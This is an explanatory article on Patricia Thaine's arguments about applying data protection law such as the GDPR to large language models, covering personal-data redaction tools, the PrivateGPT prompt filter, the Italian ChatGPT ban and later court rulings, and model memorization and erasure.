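# Patricia Thaine on data protection law and large language models

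## Thaine's early work and the privacy rules it addressed, to 2022

Patricia Thaine is a computer scientist who in 2019 co-founded Private AI, a Toronto company (now called Limina) that sells software for finding and removing personal data. In articles, interviews and talks, she has argued that data protection law already covers large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She has also argued that organizations comply best by removing personal data from text before a model receives it. As the company's chief executive, she stood to profit from this approach. Most of her reasoning predates ChatGPT. By 2022 she had concluded that the law gives organizations duties toward data they cannot find, and that finding it is harder than most of them think.

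### From speech research to Private AI

Thaine came to Toronto for graduate study in 2013 and received her master's degree in 2015, according to the University of Toronto's *Alumna Patricia Thaine turns passion for finding patterns in language into career*. She then began a doctorate, by her own account in order to start a company. She studied acoustic forensics, which examines what a recording reveals about its speaker, such as identity or education. Such details improve speech recognition. In January 2024, she recalled on The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast's *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning and NLP* that privacy hindered the work because researchers often could not obtain recordings, and those who did held a large amount of sensitive data. More generally, Thaine and Penn write in *Perfectly Privacy-Preserving AI* that developers train models on sensitive information, test them on samples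 too narrow to show what they can do, or never build them.

Her supervisor mentioned homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data. Someone with only the encrypted forms of 2 and 3 can produce the encrypted form of 5, which only the key's owner can read. Three of her 2019 papers, summarized in Datacast's *Privacy-Preserving NLP with Patricia Thaine*, applied the idea to language. One calculated the probabilities of two- and three-letter sequences over encrypted text. Another gave a way to evaluate activation functions, the curved functions inside a neural network, without decrypting the intermediate steps. The method works for any function over a bounded interval. The third paper used encrypted audio to extract the sound features that speech recognition starts with.

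In 2017 Thaine tried to build a business on these lines, with a search tool that would find words of similar meaning in encrypted documents. A couple of financial institutions took an interest, but she dropped it because it was not going to scale, she told the podcast host Brett in *From Cryptography to Compliance*. In 2019, with her doctorate on hold, she and Pieter Luitjens, another Toronto graduate, started Private AI, which instead aimed to remove personal data and leave the rest readable. In *5 Things ML Teams Should Know About Privacy and the GDPR*, Thaine (2021) explained that encryption was not enough because it does not help when an engineer has to look at the data, for instance to fix a fault.

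Thaine told TechFinitive in *Patricia Thaine, Private AI* that Private AI found its first customer in October 2020. Microsoft's venture fund co-led an investment of about $3.2 million in 2021, and the company raised another $8 million in 2022.

### The rules

She mainly had in mind the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This is broader than "personally identifiable information" (PII), the American term that Thaine usually uses. For example, a household's energy readings or an internet address that changes from day to day can be personal data.

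Direct identifiers, such as a full name or an account number, identify a person on their own. Quasi-identifiers identify a person in combination. In an unsigned white paper, Private AI (2023) gave the example of a customer in Delaware. The state alone reveals little, but very few people there are Buddhist men of Dutch nationality who take heart medication.

Under the GDPR, an organization needs a lawful basis to process personal data, and even storing data counts as processing. Article 6 lists six bases: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the organization's legitimate interests where the person's own do not outweigh them. Whichever basis the organization uses, the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Thaine quotes this requirement, called data minimization, in Private AI's *Why The Right To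 Be Forgotten Is Even Harder To Comply With* (2023). People may also ask for a copy of their data (the right of access) and, in certain cases, have it deleted (the right to erasure).

Three North American laws come up often in her work. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers for-profit businesses that handle Californians' personal information and exceed certain revenue or data volume thresholds. The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, claims clearinghouses, most health care providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. Canada's Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) covers private-sector organizations that handle personal information in commercial activity, except within provinces that have substantially similar laws.

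Thaine's popular writing is imprecise about some of these rules. Her 2021 article told engineers that the GDPR applies to EU citizens anywhere in the world and requires positive consent for collecting and using personal data. The regulation actually applies based on where the organization is established, or whether it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors them there. Citizenship is irrelevant, and consent is one of six legal bases for processing data. In *How stricter data privacy laws have redefined the ‘filing’* (2021), published by Security Boulevard the same month, she wrote that the GDPR covers only automatic processing and that the newer laws do not apply to old data. The GDPR also covers paper records in a filing system, and an organization that still stores old data is still processing it. The error about consent matters most, because it makes removing personal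 data look like the only alternative to asking everyone for permission.

### The founding argument

Her case for the company does not depend on those errors. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The law obliges an organization to keep only the personal data it needs, to disclose a person's data on request, and sometimes to delete it.
2. An organization can do none of this with data it cannot find.
3. Most of the data that organizations collect is unstructured: free text, audio, images and documents, with no labelled field to mark a name as a name.
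4. So an organization needs a tool that finds personal data in unstructured material, and should run it as early as possible, before copies spread.

The second step is nearly self-evident for access and erasure. A customer's details may be in an onboarding form, a string of emails, a call transcript and several backups, so deleting them only from the form would leave the erasure incomplete. She told Brett that when the GDPR arrived, organizations had to scramble to work out what data they held.

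The step is weaker for minimization. A company can decline to record its calls, or delete every recording after thirty days, without locating any names. Thaine acknowledges this in the Security Boulevard essay, where she calls not collecting personal data the easiest way to manage it. The detector becomes necessary when an organization wants to keep the text but remove the information that identifies people, though that is what most of her customers want.

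On the third step, Thaine put the unstructured share of organizations' data at 80% in 2021, without naming a source, and at 80 to 90% in later interviews. The figure describes the volume of data organizations collect and doesn't show how much of it is personal. A few hours of video can take up more space than a large customer database. The exact number matters little, because an organization with personal data in even a tenth of its files would have the same duty to find it.

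### Why fixed patterns fail

Before machine learning, the usual tool for finding personal information in text was the regular expression, a fixed pattern that a program searches for. Thaine often gives the example of a pattern that treats any sixteen digits in a row as a credit card number. It works on a tidy form but fails on a call transcript that Private AI describes, in which the agent asks for and receives the number four digits at a time, so sixteen digits never appear in a row.

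Other irregularities in text cause similar problems. Software that reads scanned pages may turn a zero into the letter O, which no digit pattern will match. A misspelt month also keeps a pattern from matching a date. Formats differ between languages, and speakers mix them. Someone reading 92 aloud in French, for example, says the words for four, twenty and twelve. Some words are ambiguous even in text without errors. Paris and June may be people's names, and only the rest of the sentence can show whether they are.

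This is why Thaine wanted software that judges by context. But she thinks a general-purpose language model is a poor detector. She said on The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast that such a model handles the basic examples, but that covering unusual cases takes "years and years" of data collection. Her company looked for about 50 kinds of information in 52 languages, some 2,600 combinations, while new laws and new transcription systems kept changing what it had to detect.

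### How accurate detectors are

In 2023 she told SafetyDetectives that the company aimed for at least 99.5% accuracy on its clients' data. On the podcast in January 2024, she gave the aim as at least 99% for highly sensitive items such as names and card numbers, and called reaching it "a process".

Accuracy can mean several things. Researchers normally compare a tool's output with text that people have marked up by hand, and report both recall, the share of real identifiers the tool found, and precision, the share of its finds that were correct. If 99% means recall, a company that runs a million identifiers through the tool leaves 10,000 exposed. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in a document with twenty identifiers is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

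Private AI's website claimed "99.5%+ accuracy". According to a footnote, the company calculated the error rate by dividing the number of personal words its tool missed by the total number of words in the test, 268,000. An error rate of 0.5% would mean at most 1,340 missed words. If one word in ten was personal, the tool's recall could be as low as 95%. By this measure, a program that found nothing in a text with 5% personal words would also score 95%. Private AI later conceded the point in its unsigned testing guide, *How to Properly Benchmark PII Detection Solutions* (2025), warning that this ratio "hides the true performance of the model".

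Thaine (2025) reported better figures in *The Specialization Gap*. On about 45,000 words of English, her company's tool missed between 0.2% and 7% of the personal data, depending on the material, while general-purpose services missed between 13.8% and 46.5%. The company ran this test itself, and a 7% miss rate would still leave 70,000 of every million identifiers exposed. Armilla AI published an outside assessment, *Private AI’s PII Redaction Model* (2024), but Private AI commissioned it and supplied some of the data, and Armilla sells a warranty on the product. Armilla passed the model on every count and noted that its performance fell in proportion to scanning errors and misspellings.

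Independent researchers have mostly tested other tools. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages, covering 51 types of personal information. F1 in the table below combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The last column gives recall on the most sensitive items, such as health, religion and date of birth.

| Detector | Kind | F1 | Recall, most sensitive items |
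|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Presidio | Fixed patterns plus a small language-processing model | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | Small specialist model | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Small specialist model | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | General language model | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model | 0.636 | 0.77 |

On this evidence, Thaine was right about fixed patterns, but the general language models she had dismissed outperformed the specialist systems. A language model also wrote the test records, which may have favored the language models. All five systems fell far short of 99%. OpenAI reports 98% recall for the same Privacy Filter on a different test, so readers need to know the test material to interpret a headline figure. OpenAI also found that a little extra training on data from a particular field raised the filter's F1 from 54% to 96%, which fits Thaine's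 view that a detector has to learn its customers' data.

Pattern matching still works well on rigid formats. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of scanned documents, found that Presidio caught 97% of the documents with a Social Security number and Microsoft's Azure service only 70%. Names in running prose are harder to detect. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) found that Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3% of the legal cases it examined, the Privacy Filter in 66.6%, and a tool built on the general model GPT-5.4 in 22.8%.

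Some evidence favors specialist software. *RedactionBench* (2026) reports that small language models further trained for the task performed worse than even smaller purpose-built detectors. In *PrivacyBench V2.5*, Tonic.ai, another seller of de-identification software, scores its own system at 95.3% and the best general model, GPT-6 Astra, at 90.1%, though these scores cover the replacement of personal data as well as its detection. Well-tuned specialist software may therefore still perform better, but by much less than Thaine's 2024 remarks implied. It can also run on the customer's own machines, whereas an organization that sends text to an outside model to find personal data has already disclosed that data.

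Thaine went further on the podcast and said that her company had "over and over" seen its system outperform people, though it had not yet put in the resources for a research paper. This is plausible, since tired readers miss things. *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes*, from 2020, states that automatic systems already surpassed human annotators, but only after full customization. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, a hospital comparison, reports a weaker result: the best tool, from Azure, reached a recall of 0.950, "approaching clinician performance". Private AI's own claim remains an assertion until the company publishes a test against human readers.

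### "Wishful regulation"

If even good detectors leak, the GDPR required something that nobody could fully deliver in 2018. Thaine agrees, and she approves of the requirement. On the podcast, she called the GDPR a "forward-thinking, wishful regulation", said that much of the technology it needs "doesn't even exist yet", and added that engineers were building that technology because the law required it. She had made the same argument in 2021, when she wrote about how quickly law can propel innovation.

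Her company's history only partly supports this. The GDPR created buyers, and a number of firms appeared to serve them. But she also told Brett that machine learning became good enough for the problem only around 2019, an advance that owed little to privacy law. She said Private AI's first customers were in the United States and Canada. Some customers came because a contract required them to remove identifiers before they could have the data. It seems fairer to say that the law created much of the demand for products that machine learning made possible.

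"Wishful" also describes some parts of the GDPR better than others. Article 25, on privacy by design, takes account of the state of the art and the cost of implementation, so an organization need not use tools that do not exist. The rights of access and erasure contain no such general allowance. Thaine's example of a missing technology was a way to answer access requests across unstructured data without overburdening an organization that has many customers. In January 2024, more than five years after the GDPR took effect, she still considered it unbuilt.

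## ChatGPT, the Italian order and removing personal data from prompts, 2023

Until late 2022, Thaine's argument mostly concerned data that organizations stored. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November, made it easy for their employees to send that data to another company, for example by pasting in a customer's letter. Seven weeks later, Private AI's post *Addressing Privacy and the GDPR in ChatGPT and Large Language Models* (2023) argued that each business must identify the personal data in its users' text and remove or replace it before sending the text to ChatGPT. The post has no byline, so the argument is the company's and not necessarily Thaine's.

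The post's writer asked ChatGPT how it deals with personal data and printed the reply. According to the reply, users are responsible for taking precautions, and OpenAI had built safety mechanisms called "davinci-coding" and "curie". Davinci and Curie were actually versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The writer did not correct the mistake before turning to the duties of businesses.

The law itself gives the conclusion better support. Under the GDPR, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller" and is responsible for what happens to it. A shop that puts a customer's complaint into a chatbot is still the controller of that complaint, but the GDPR doesn't forbid the shop from sending it. A controller may hire another company to process data on its instructions, provided the two sign a suitable contract and the controller has a lawful basis. Private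 AI's *Privacy and Compliance Considerations for ChatGPT Applications* (2023), another unsigned post, described such a contract. Under OpenAI's terms for businesses that built on its models, OpenAI kept their data in identifiable form for 30 days and used it to improve its products only if they opted in.

Removing personal data is therefore one way to comply, but it isn't always necessary. The January post's conclusion that replacement "prevents non-compliance" with laws like the GDPR also goes too far, because the business still holds the original letter and its customer can still ask to see it.

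### How PrivateGPT works

Private AI launched PrivateGPT, a filter that sits between a user and ChatGPT, on 1 May 2023. In IT Business' *Private AI says its new offering allows firms to safely leverage ChatGPT*, Thaine said work on it had begun in mid-March, once it was clear that most organizations were blocking the chatbot. Her best-known statement on the law is in the launch release, Private AI's *Introducing PrivateGPT* (2023), where she said that large language models "are not excluded from data protection laws" and named the GDPR, HIPAA, PCI DSS and the CPPA.

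The main claim is correct, since neither the GDPR nor HIPAA exempts language models. The list is less precise, because PCI DSS is a security standard that card companies impose by contract, and the CPPA was a Canadian bill. Her practical point was that organizations that share personal information with third parties "lose control over how that data is stored and used".

PrivateGPT handles a prompt in four steps:

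1. **Detect.** Software in the customer's own environment looks for more than 50 types of personal data in 49 languages.
2. **Replace.** It swaps each item for a label, such as PHONE_NUMBER_1, and keeps track of what the label stands for.
3. **Send.** Only the altered prompt goes to OpenAI.
4. **Restore.** When the answer comes back, the software puts the original details in place of the labels.

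Users can switch off the replacement of particular types of data when ChatGPT needs them, or switch off the filter altogether.

An example in the January post shows when this works. A customer writes that they bought a Miele vacuum cleaner for hardwood floors and can't get it to run. The message also mentions a country where the customer once lived, the date of their mother's birthday party, the price of the machine and a phone number. The company shows one version of the message with labels and one with invented values. The last column below adds questions the customer might have asked instead.

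| Detail | Label | Invented value | Question whose answer depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of former residence | LOCATION_COUNTRY_1 | Singapore | What wood are floors there usually made of? |
| Date of the party | DOB_1 | July 4 | Will a spare part arrive in time? |
| Price | MONEY_1 | 5,000 dollars | Did I pay too much? |
| Phone number | PHONE_NUMBER_1 | A number beginning with 44 | Which country's service line should I call? |

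None of the four details matters to the question the customer actually asked, so there was never a good reason to send OpenAI the phone number. The answer depends on the make of the machine and the type of floor. Both stay in the prompt, so the filter doesn't make this answer worse.

But replacing the date can make the answer wrong. Suppose the customer writes on June 10, the party is on June 14, and a spare part takes ten days to arrive. Given the invented date of July 4, the model will wrongly answer that the part will come in time. Step four can't repair this, since the answer may be a plain "yes", with no date for the software to restore. Given a label instead of a date, the model could at least reply with a question about when the party is. Invented values make a prompt read naturally, but the model's answer then rests on false facts. The values can also contradict each other. Here,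 44 is the dialling code for Britain, but the invented country is Singapore.

Users can switch off the replacement of dates, but OpenAI then receives the real ones. Someone has to decide, for each prompt or in a general setting, which details the task needs. The company wrote that replacement "often leads to little or no change in output utility", but gave no measurements. The claim is plausible for a request to fix a letter's grammar, but much less so for questions about deadlines, prices or medical histories.

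### The consent claim

At the launch Thaine also said that the GDPR "requires companies to get consent for all uses of their users' personal data". She told IT Business much the same and added that the consent must be "positive" and cover specific purposes. The January post lists positive consent first among five legal duties.

This repeats the error in her 2021 article. A shop that answers a customer's question about a vacuum cleaner would normally rely on its contract with the customer or its legitimate interests, not on consent. The ChatGPT dispute had already produced a public example of a basis other than consent. On 11 April, less than three weeks before the launch, Italy's data protection authority let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest as its basis for training its models on users' data, but ruled out contract (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*,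 2023).

A bank with ten years of recorded support calls, for example, may be able to use them on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking every caller for permission. It would have to weigh its interests against those of the callers, tell callers what it is doing and let them object. Thaine's claim is closest to the law for data about health, religion and other sensitive matters, where Article 9 of the GDPR sets an extra condition that organizations often meet by getting explicit consent.

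In the same interview she made a stronger argument, that companies "should only use the personal data they need to use". Even with a customer's full consent, a shop would not need to send the customer's phone number to OpenAI.

### Whether a filtered prompt is still personal data

PrivateGPT can reverse its replacements, so it pseudonymizes the prompt. The prompt remains personal data for the business, which holds the key. Whether it was also personal data for OpenAI was an open question in May 2023. Five days before the launch, the EU's General Court had ruled on a similar transfer in a case between the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The Court of Justice decided the appeal in September 2025.

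The SRB had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español, a failed Spanish bank, for comments about compensation. It then passed some comments to Deloitte, a consulting firm, with random codes in place of names. Only the SRB could link the codes back to people, as datenschutz notizen explains. Several of those affected complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

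The judges held that pseudonymized data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). If replacing the names leaves a recipient unable to identify anyone, the data are no longer personal for that recipient. Inside Privacy describes the test as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. But the duty of the Single Resolution Board (SRB) to inform people arose when it collected their comments, and the judges assessed that duty from the SRB's side, regardless of what Deloitte could work out. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the definitions are identical to the GDPR's, as Baker Botts points out in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

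On this reasoning, the labelled vacuum-cleaner message is probably not personal data in OpenAI's hands as far as the customer is concerned. It describes someone with a common appliance and a wooden floor, and OpenAI has no reasonable way to get the missing details from the shop. Other prompts would still be personal data. If a prompt keeps the job title and employer of a town's only surgeon, anyone can find the name with a web search. An employee who asks about her own sick leave writes from an account that may carry her name and email address. If the detector misses even one name, that can also make the whole prompt personal data.

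The business gains less from the ruling, because it still needs a lawful basis for handling the customer's message and must still tell customers who will receive their data. A company that bought PrivateGPT but left OpenAI out of its privacy notice would risk repeating the SRB's mistake.

Both points may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, one would confirm legitimate interest as a basis for training AI. Another would specify in the definition of personal data that information is not personal for an organization that cannot reasonably identify the person. In June 2026 the law firm ADVANT Nctm still treated the outcome as open in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). If the EU adopts both amendments, the consent claim will be further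 from the law than it was in 2023, and the legal case for filtering prompts will be stronger.

### The Italian case

On 20 March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later said the bug might also have exposed payment-related information of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. On 30 March the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

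Fortune reported that the Garante had four main complaints. OpenAI had not told users, or the people whose data it had used for training, what it was doing with their information. It had identified no legal basis for that use. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also did not check ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. OpenAI replied that it believed it complied with the GDPR, and switched ChatGPT off in Italy.

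Andy Patel, a researcher at the security company WithSecure, called the decision an "overreaction" in ITPro's *Italy's ChatGPT ban branded an "overreaction" by experts*. He argued that Italy had cut itself off from an important tool, and that individual organizations should tell their staff not to give ChatGPT sensitive company data. The second argument is close to Thaine's, since he and Thaine both leave it to the business to control what goes into the prompt. But it doesn't address the Garante's four complaints, which were about OpenAI's conduct and which no company policy on prompts could have resolved. His first argument is stronger, since the order took the service away from everyone in Italy before the investigation was finished.

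The service was off for about four weeks. Garante Privacy set nine conditions in its order of 11 April, seven of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a notice about its training data, change its stated legal basis and ask users their age. It also had to let people object to the use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT. If the chatbot got facts about someone wrong, OpenAI had to offer to correct the data or, if that was technically impossible, to erase it. Later, OpenAI was to produce a plan to verify users' ages and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

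ChatGPT returned on 28 April, Chan (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists changes that OpenAI made across Europe, including an online opt-out form, a longer privacy policy and a "welcome back" page linking to the new notices. According to The Decoder (2023), the Garante acknowledged these steps but kept investigating, partly through a taskforce set up that month by the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators. In an interim report in May 2024, the taskforce took the view that OpenAI could not use its terms of service to make individual users responsible for GDPR compliance. It also wanted developers to delete or anonymize scraped personal data before training.

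In January 2024 the Garante formally notified OpenAI of suspected violations. On 2 November it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had given people too little information, had no age verification and had not run the campaign ordered in 2023. These findings did not include accuracy, one of the original complaints.

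OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds, without examining any of these findings. When a company has an establishment in an EU country, that country's regulator leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when ChatGPT launched, so any national regulator could act. But in February 2024 the Irish regulator recognized OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary, and the judge held that the case belonged to that regulator from then on. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge answered that any case without a final decision had to move to the lead regulator, and that jurisdiction could not depend on how a regulator classified the violation. Other national authorities had already sent their files to Ireland.

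Neither side has therefore won on the substance. One commentator at the Cross-Border Data Forum had doubted that the fine was proportionate but thought the findings "difficult to contest on the merits". ADVANT Nctm expected the Irish regulator to take up the findings. The Garante has continued to pursue similar failings elsewhere, and in July 2026 it fined the US operator of the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, citing its privacy notices and age checks among other things, as reported in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

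### What filtering prompts would have changed

Thaine brought up the Italian ban in a talk at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference in May 2024. In Rappler's (2024) account, she listed it with the March 2023 bug and the EU taskforce in a history of privacy problems with chatbots, and did not say whether the Garante was right. She did complain, when discussing what counts as personally identifiable information, that nobody can build technology to comply with rules "that even regulators don't necessarily agree upon".

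Her company, Private AI, had been more definite. In its July 2023 post, it credited pressure from regulators, such as the Italian ban, for OpenAI's opt-in rule on using business data and its limits on how long it kept the data. But OpenAI had announced both changes for business customers on 1 March, four weeks before the emergency order, and neither is among the Garante's nine conditions.

The Garante's complaints overlap little with the problem that PrivateGPT solves:

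| Complaint against OpenAI | Effect of filtering prompts |
|---|---|
| Bug that exposed users' data | Partial: keeps detected identifiers out of chats, but not out of billing records |
| No legal basis for training | Partial for users' chats, none for text scraped from the web |
| Poor notices | None |
| False statements about people | None |
| No age checks | None |

The first row matters because Private AI used the bug to promote PrivateGPT, promising companies that the filter would keep bugs and breaches from exposing any personal information. A bank that filtered its prompts would have had fewer customer names to lose from its employees' chats. But the names, email addresses and partial card numbers that OpenAI disclosed came from its own subscribers' payment details, which a prompt filter would not have protected.

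The filter can keep its users from seeing ChatGPT's false claims about people. When someone asks about a named person through PrivateGPT, the filter replaces the name with a label, so ChatGPT never receives the name. Someone who asks the same question without the filter can still get a false answer.

The Garante's order dealt with OpenAI's own conduct. None of its nine conditions concerned what a company may put into a prompt, so the Italian case neither confirms nor undermines Thaine's advice that businesses remove personal data from their prompts. To meet the complaint about scraped text, OpenAI would have to remove personal data before training. It told Fortune in 2023 that it already worked to reduce such data. Thaine also sells software for that stage, and in her 2024 talk she described it as a "PII firewall" for prompts and for data used to train or fine-tune models.

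## Personal data in trained models and the right to erasure, 2023 to 2024

A company that runs a language model on its own servers doesn't send its prompts to OpenAI, so it has little use for a filter like PrivateGPT. In the episode of The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast released on 2 January 2024, Thaine called the belief that running a model this way ends a company's privacy problems "very, very untrue".

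Her reason is that such a company will normally fine-tune the model, training it further on the company's own documents. If those documents contain personal data, the model may repeat the data to anyone who can query it. The model therefore needs "the same levels of access controls as that original data".

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its personnel files to help the human resources department write reviews, then opens the model to all staff. Only human resources and her manager can open the original file on Ana, an employee, but a colleague who asks the model why she was away in March may get the true reason or an invented one. Because the model has no separate file for Ana, the company can't block access to her information without closing the whole model to everyone outside human resources. It could instead train a separate model for each group of staff, each with its own permissions,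 but Thaine said that managing access to different models would become "a complete nightmare".

Thaine advised companies to remove the personal details a model doesn't need before fine-tuning it. She didn't mention that a company can instead keep the files out of training and have its software look up the relevant ones when someone asks a question, subject to the usual permissions. Ana's manager would then get answers from Ana's file, but her colleagues wouldn't. This works better for questions about individuals, while fine-tuning is more useful for teaching a model how the company writes its reviews. Few reviews need a real name for that purpose, so Thaine's advice has little downside there.

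### How models memorize

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it predicts, to make the correct continuation more likely. General patterns are often enough to predict what comes next, such as "sincerely" after "Yours" at the end of a letter. But no general pattern predicts the digits of Ana's phone number, so the model can get better at predicting them only by retaining them.

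Some memorization is useful because models need it to answer factual questions, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. According to Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, larger models memorize more, and text that appears many times in the training data is more likely to be memorized. Memorized text is also easier to extract when the prompt includes a longer excerpt from the original. They cite a 2024 estimate that models can memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training text word for word. Even at the lower figure, a model trained on a trillion words would memorize a billion of them.

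Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured how much of individual books language models had memorized in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave each model 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, had at least a 50% chance of doing this for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. The figure for a Meta model of similar size from 2023 was 4.4%. Llama 3.1 70B's figure for *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, was only 0.13%.

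The gap between the two books matters for privacy, even though they are novels rather than personal records. Fans quote Harry Potter all over the web, while a private person's address may appear on a single page, so an average memorization rate is a poor measure of the risk to one person. Fine-tuning can raise that risk because a company often runs a small set of documents through the model several times.

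### The South Korean chatbot

In her May 2024 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Thaine also cited a South Korean chatbot that had exposed names, nicknames and home addresses in its replies, as Rappler reported. The chatbot, Iruda, had the persona of a 20-year-old student. Its replies did not come from memorization, although they seem to be an example of it.

ScatterLab, the company behind Iruda, collected private messages through two of its other apps. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, it put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, and Iruda answered users by selecting one of them. Any address in a reply therefore came from that database, not from the model's parameters. ScatterLab also trained its algorithms on 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 users, without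 deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It also posted models on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with 1,431 messages that revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, about $92,900.

The case supports Thaine's advice, since removing names and addresses from the database would have kept them out of Iruda's replies, but it isn't evidence that models memorize. ScatterLab could also have stopped Iruda from sending a woman's messages by erasing them from the database, but this would not have changed the models already trained on the larger collection.

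### Erasing a person from a model

An organization can erase a customer from a database by finding the record, deleting it and searching again to confirm that it is gone. It can't search a model's parameters this way. Each training document slightly changes many parameters that other documents also change, so no particular set of parameters belongs to the customer. The only way to learn what the model has retained about the customer is to prompt it and study the answers, and even if many prompts reveal nothing, another might. The same problem affects the right of access, because the organization can't give the customer a complete copy of what the model holds about them.

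An organization has three main options:

| Method | What it removes | What a check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the person's data | All influence of the data, if the developer finds every copy | That the new training set does not contain the data |
| Machine unlearning | Some or all of the influence, depending on the method | Usually only that the tested prompts no longer produce the data |
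| Output filtering | Nothing from the model, only the answers that users see | That the filter blocks the tested answers |

Retraining is the most reliable method, but Nolte and colleagues point out that the energy alone for training a large model can cost several million dollars. No developer will spend that on each request, though it could leave the data of the people who asked out of its next model. The personnel model is much easier to fix, because the company can fine-tune the original model again without Ana's file at a small fraction of the cost. Thaine's warning about fine-tuned models is sound, but they are also the easiest models for a company to rebuild.

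Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining the whole model when someone's data must be erased. One method divides the training data among several smaller models, so that the developer has to retrain only the one that used that person's data. The developer must plan for this before training. Other methods adjust a finished model to make certain text less likely.

Nolte and colleagues tried a related technique, which edits single facts, on GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion parameters. They chose a public fact to avoid exposing a private person. The model originally completed a sentence about the US president's last name with "Trump", and they changed the answer to "Macron". The edited model gave the new name and still answered an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower as before. But when they asked about the president in different words, it again answered "Trump". They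 tested only one fact in one old model, and the president's name appears in training data far more often than Ana's would. Even so, the result shows why success on the original prompt can't prove erasure.

Output filtering is quick and cheap, and the same paper suggests that it may be enough for some providers. But the provider has to keep Ana's name on a list to block answers about her, and the filter may also block answers about other people with the same name. Anyone who gets a copy of the model can run it without the filter.

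### Does a model contain personal data in the legal sense?

A person can demand erasure from a model only if the model contains her personal data in the legal sense. In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models contain no personal data. A model breaks the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". It stores these fragments along with numbers that express how they relate to one another, but it has no entry for Mia Müller. The Court of Justice had treated codes such as internet addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or to something that person owns, but the commissioner argued that word fragments do not point to anyone in this way.

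It followed that people could demand erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model, and that a business could lawfully use a model even if its developer had trained it unlawfully.

If the argument from fragments were right, Mia Müller's name in a word processor would not be personal data either, because it is stored as a series of numbers, one for each letter, and none of those numbers is about her. The test is whether someone can get information about her back out. Nolte and colleagues similarly reply that the GDPR disregards the format of the data, and that a user can ask a model about a named person, which is impossible with a table of statistics. They add that information can be personal data even if it is partly wrong.

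The commissioner's better argument was that extracting training data takes effort, which matters because data are personal only if someone can reasonably identify the person. Extraction requires expertise and may be illegal in Germany. Researchers had reported an attack that cost only about $200, but the commissioner objected that this covered the queries and not the experts' time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. The objection is fair for a stranger who attacks ChatGPT, but much weaker for the personnel model, where the company holds the training files and a colleague may learn about Ana's illness simply by asking, without having to compare the answer with the original file.

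The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) took up the question at the Irish regulator's request. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on 17 December, rejected the general claim that trained models are anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

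1. Someone extracts that person's data directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains the data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

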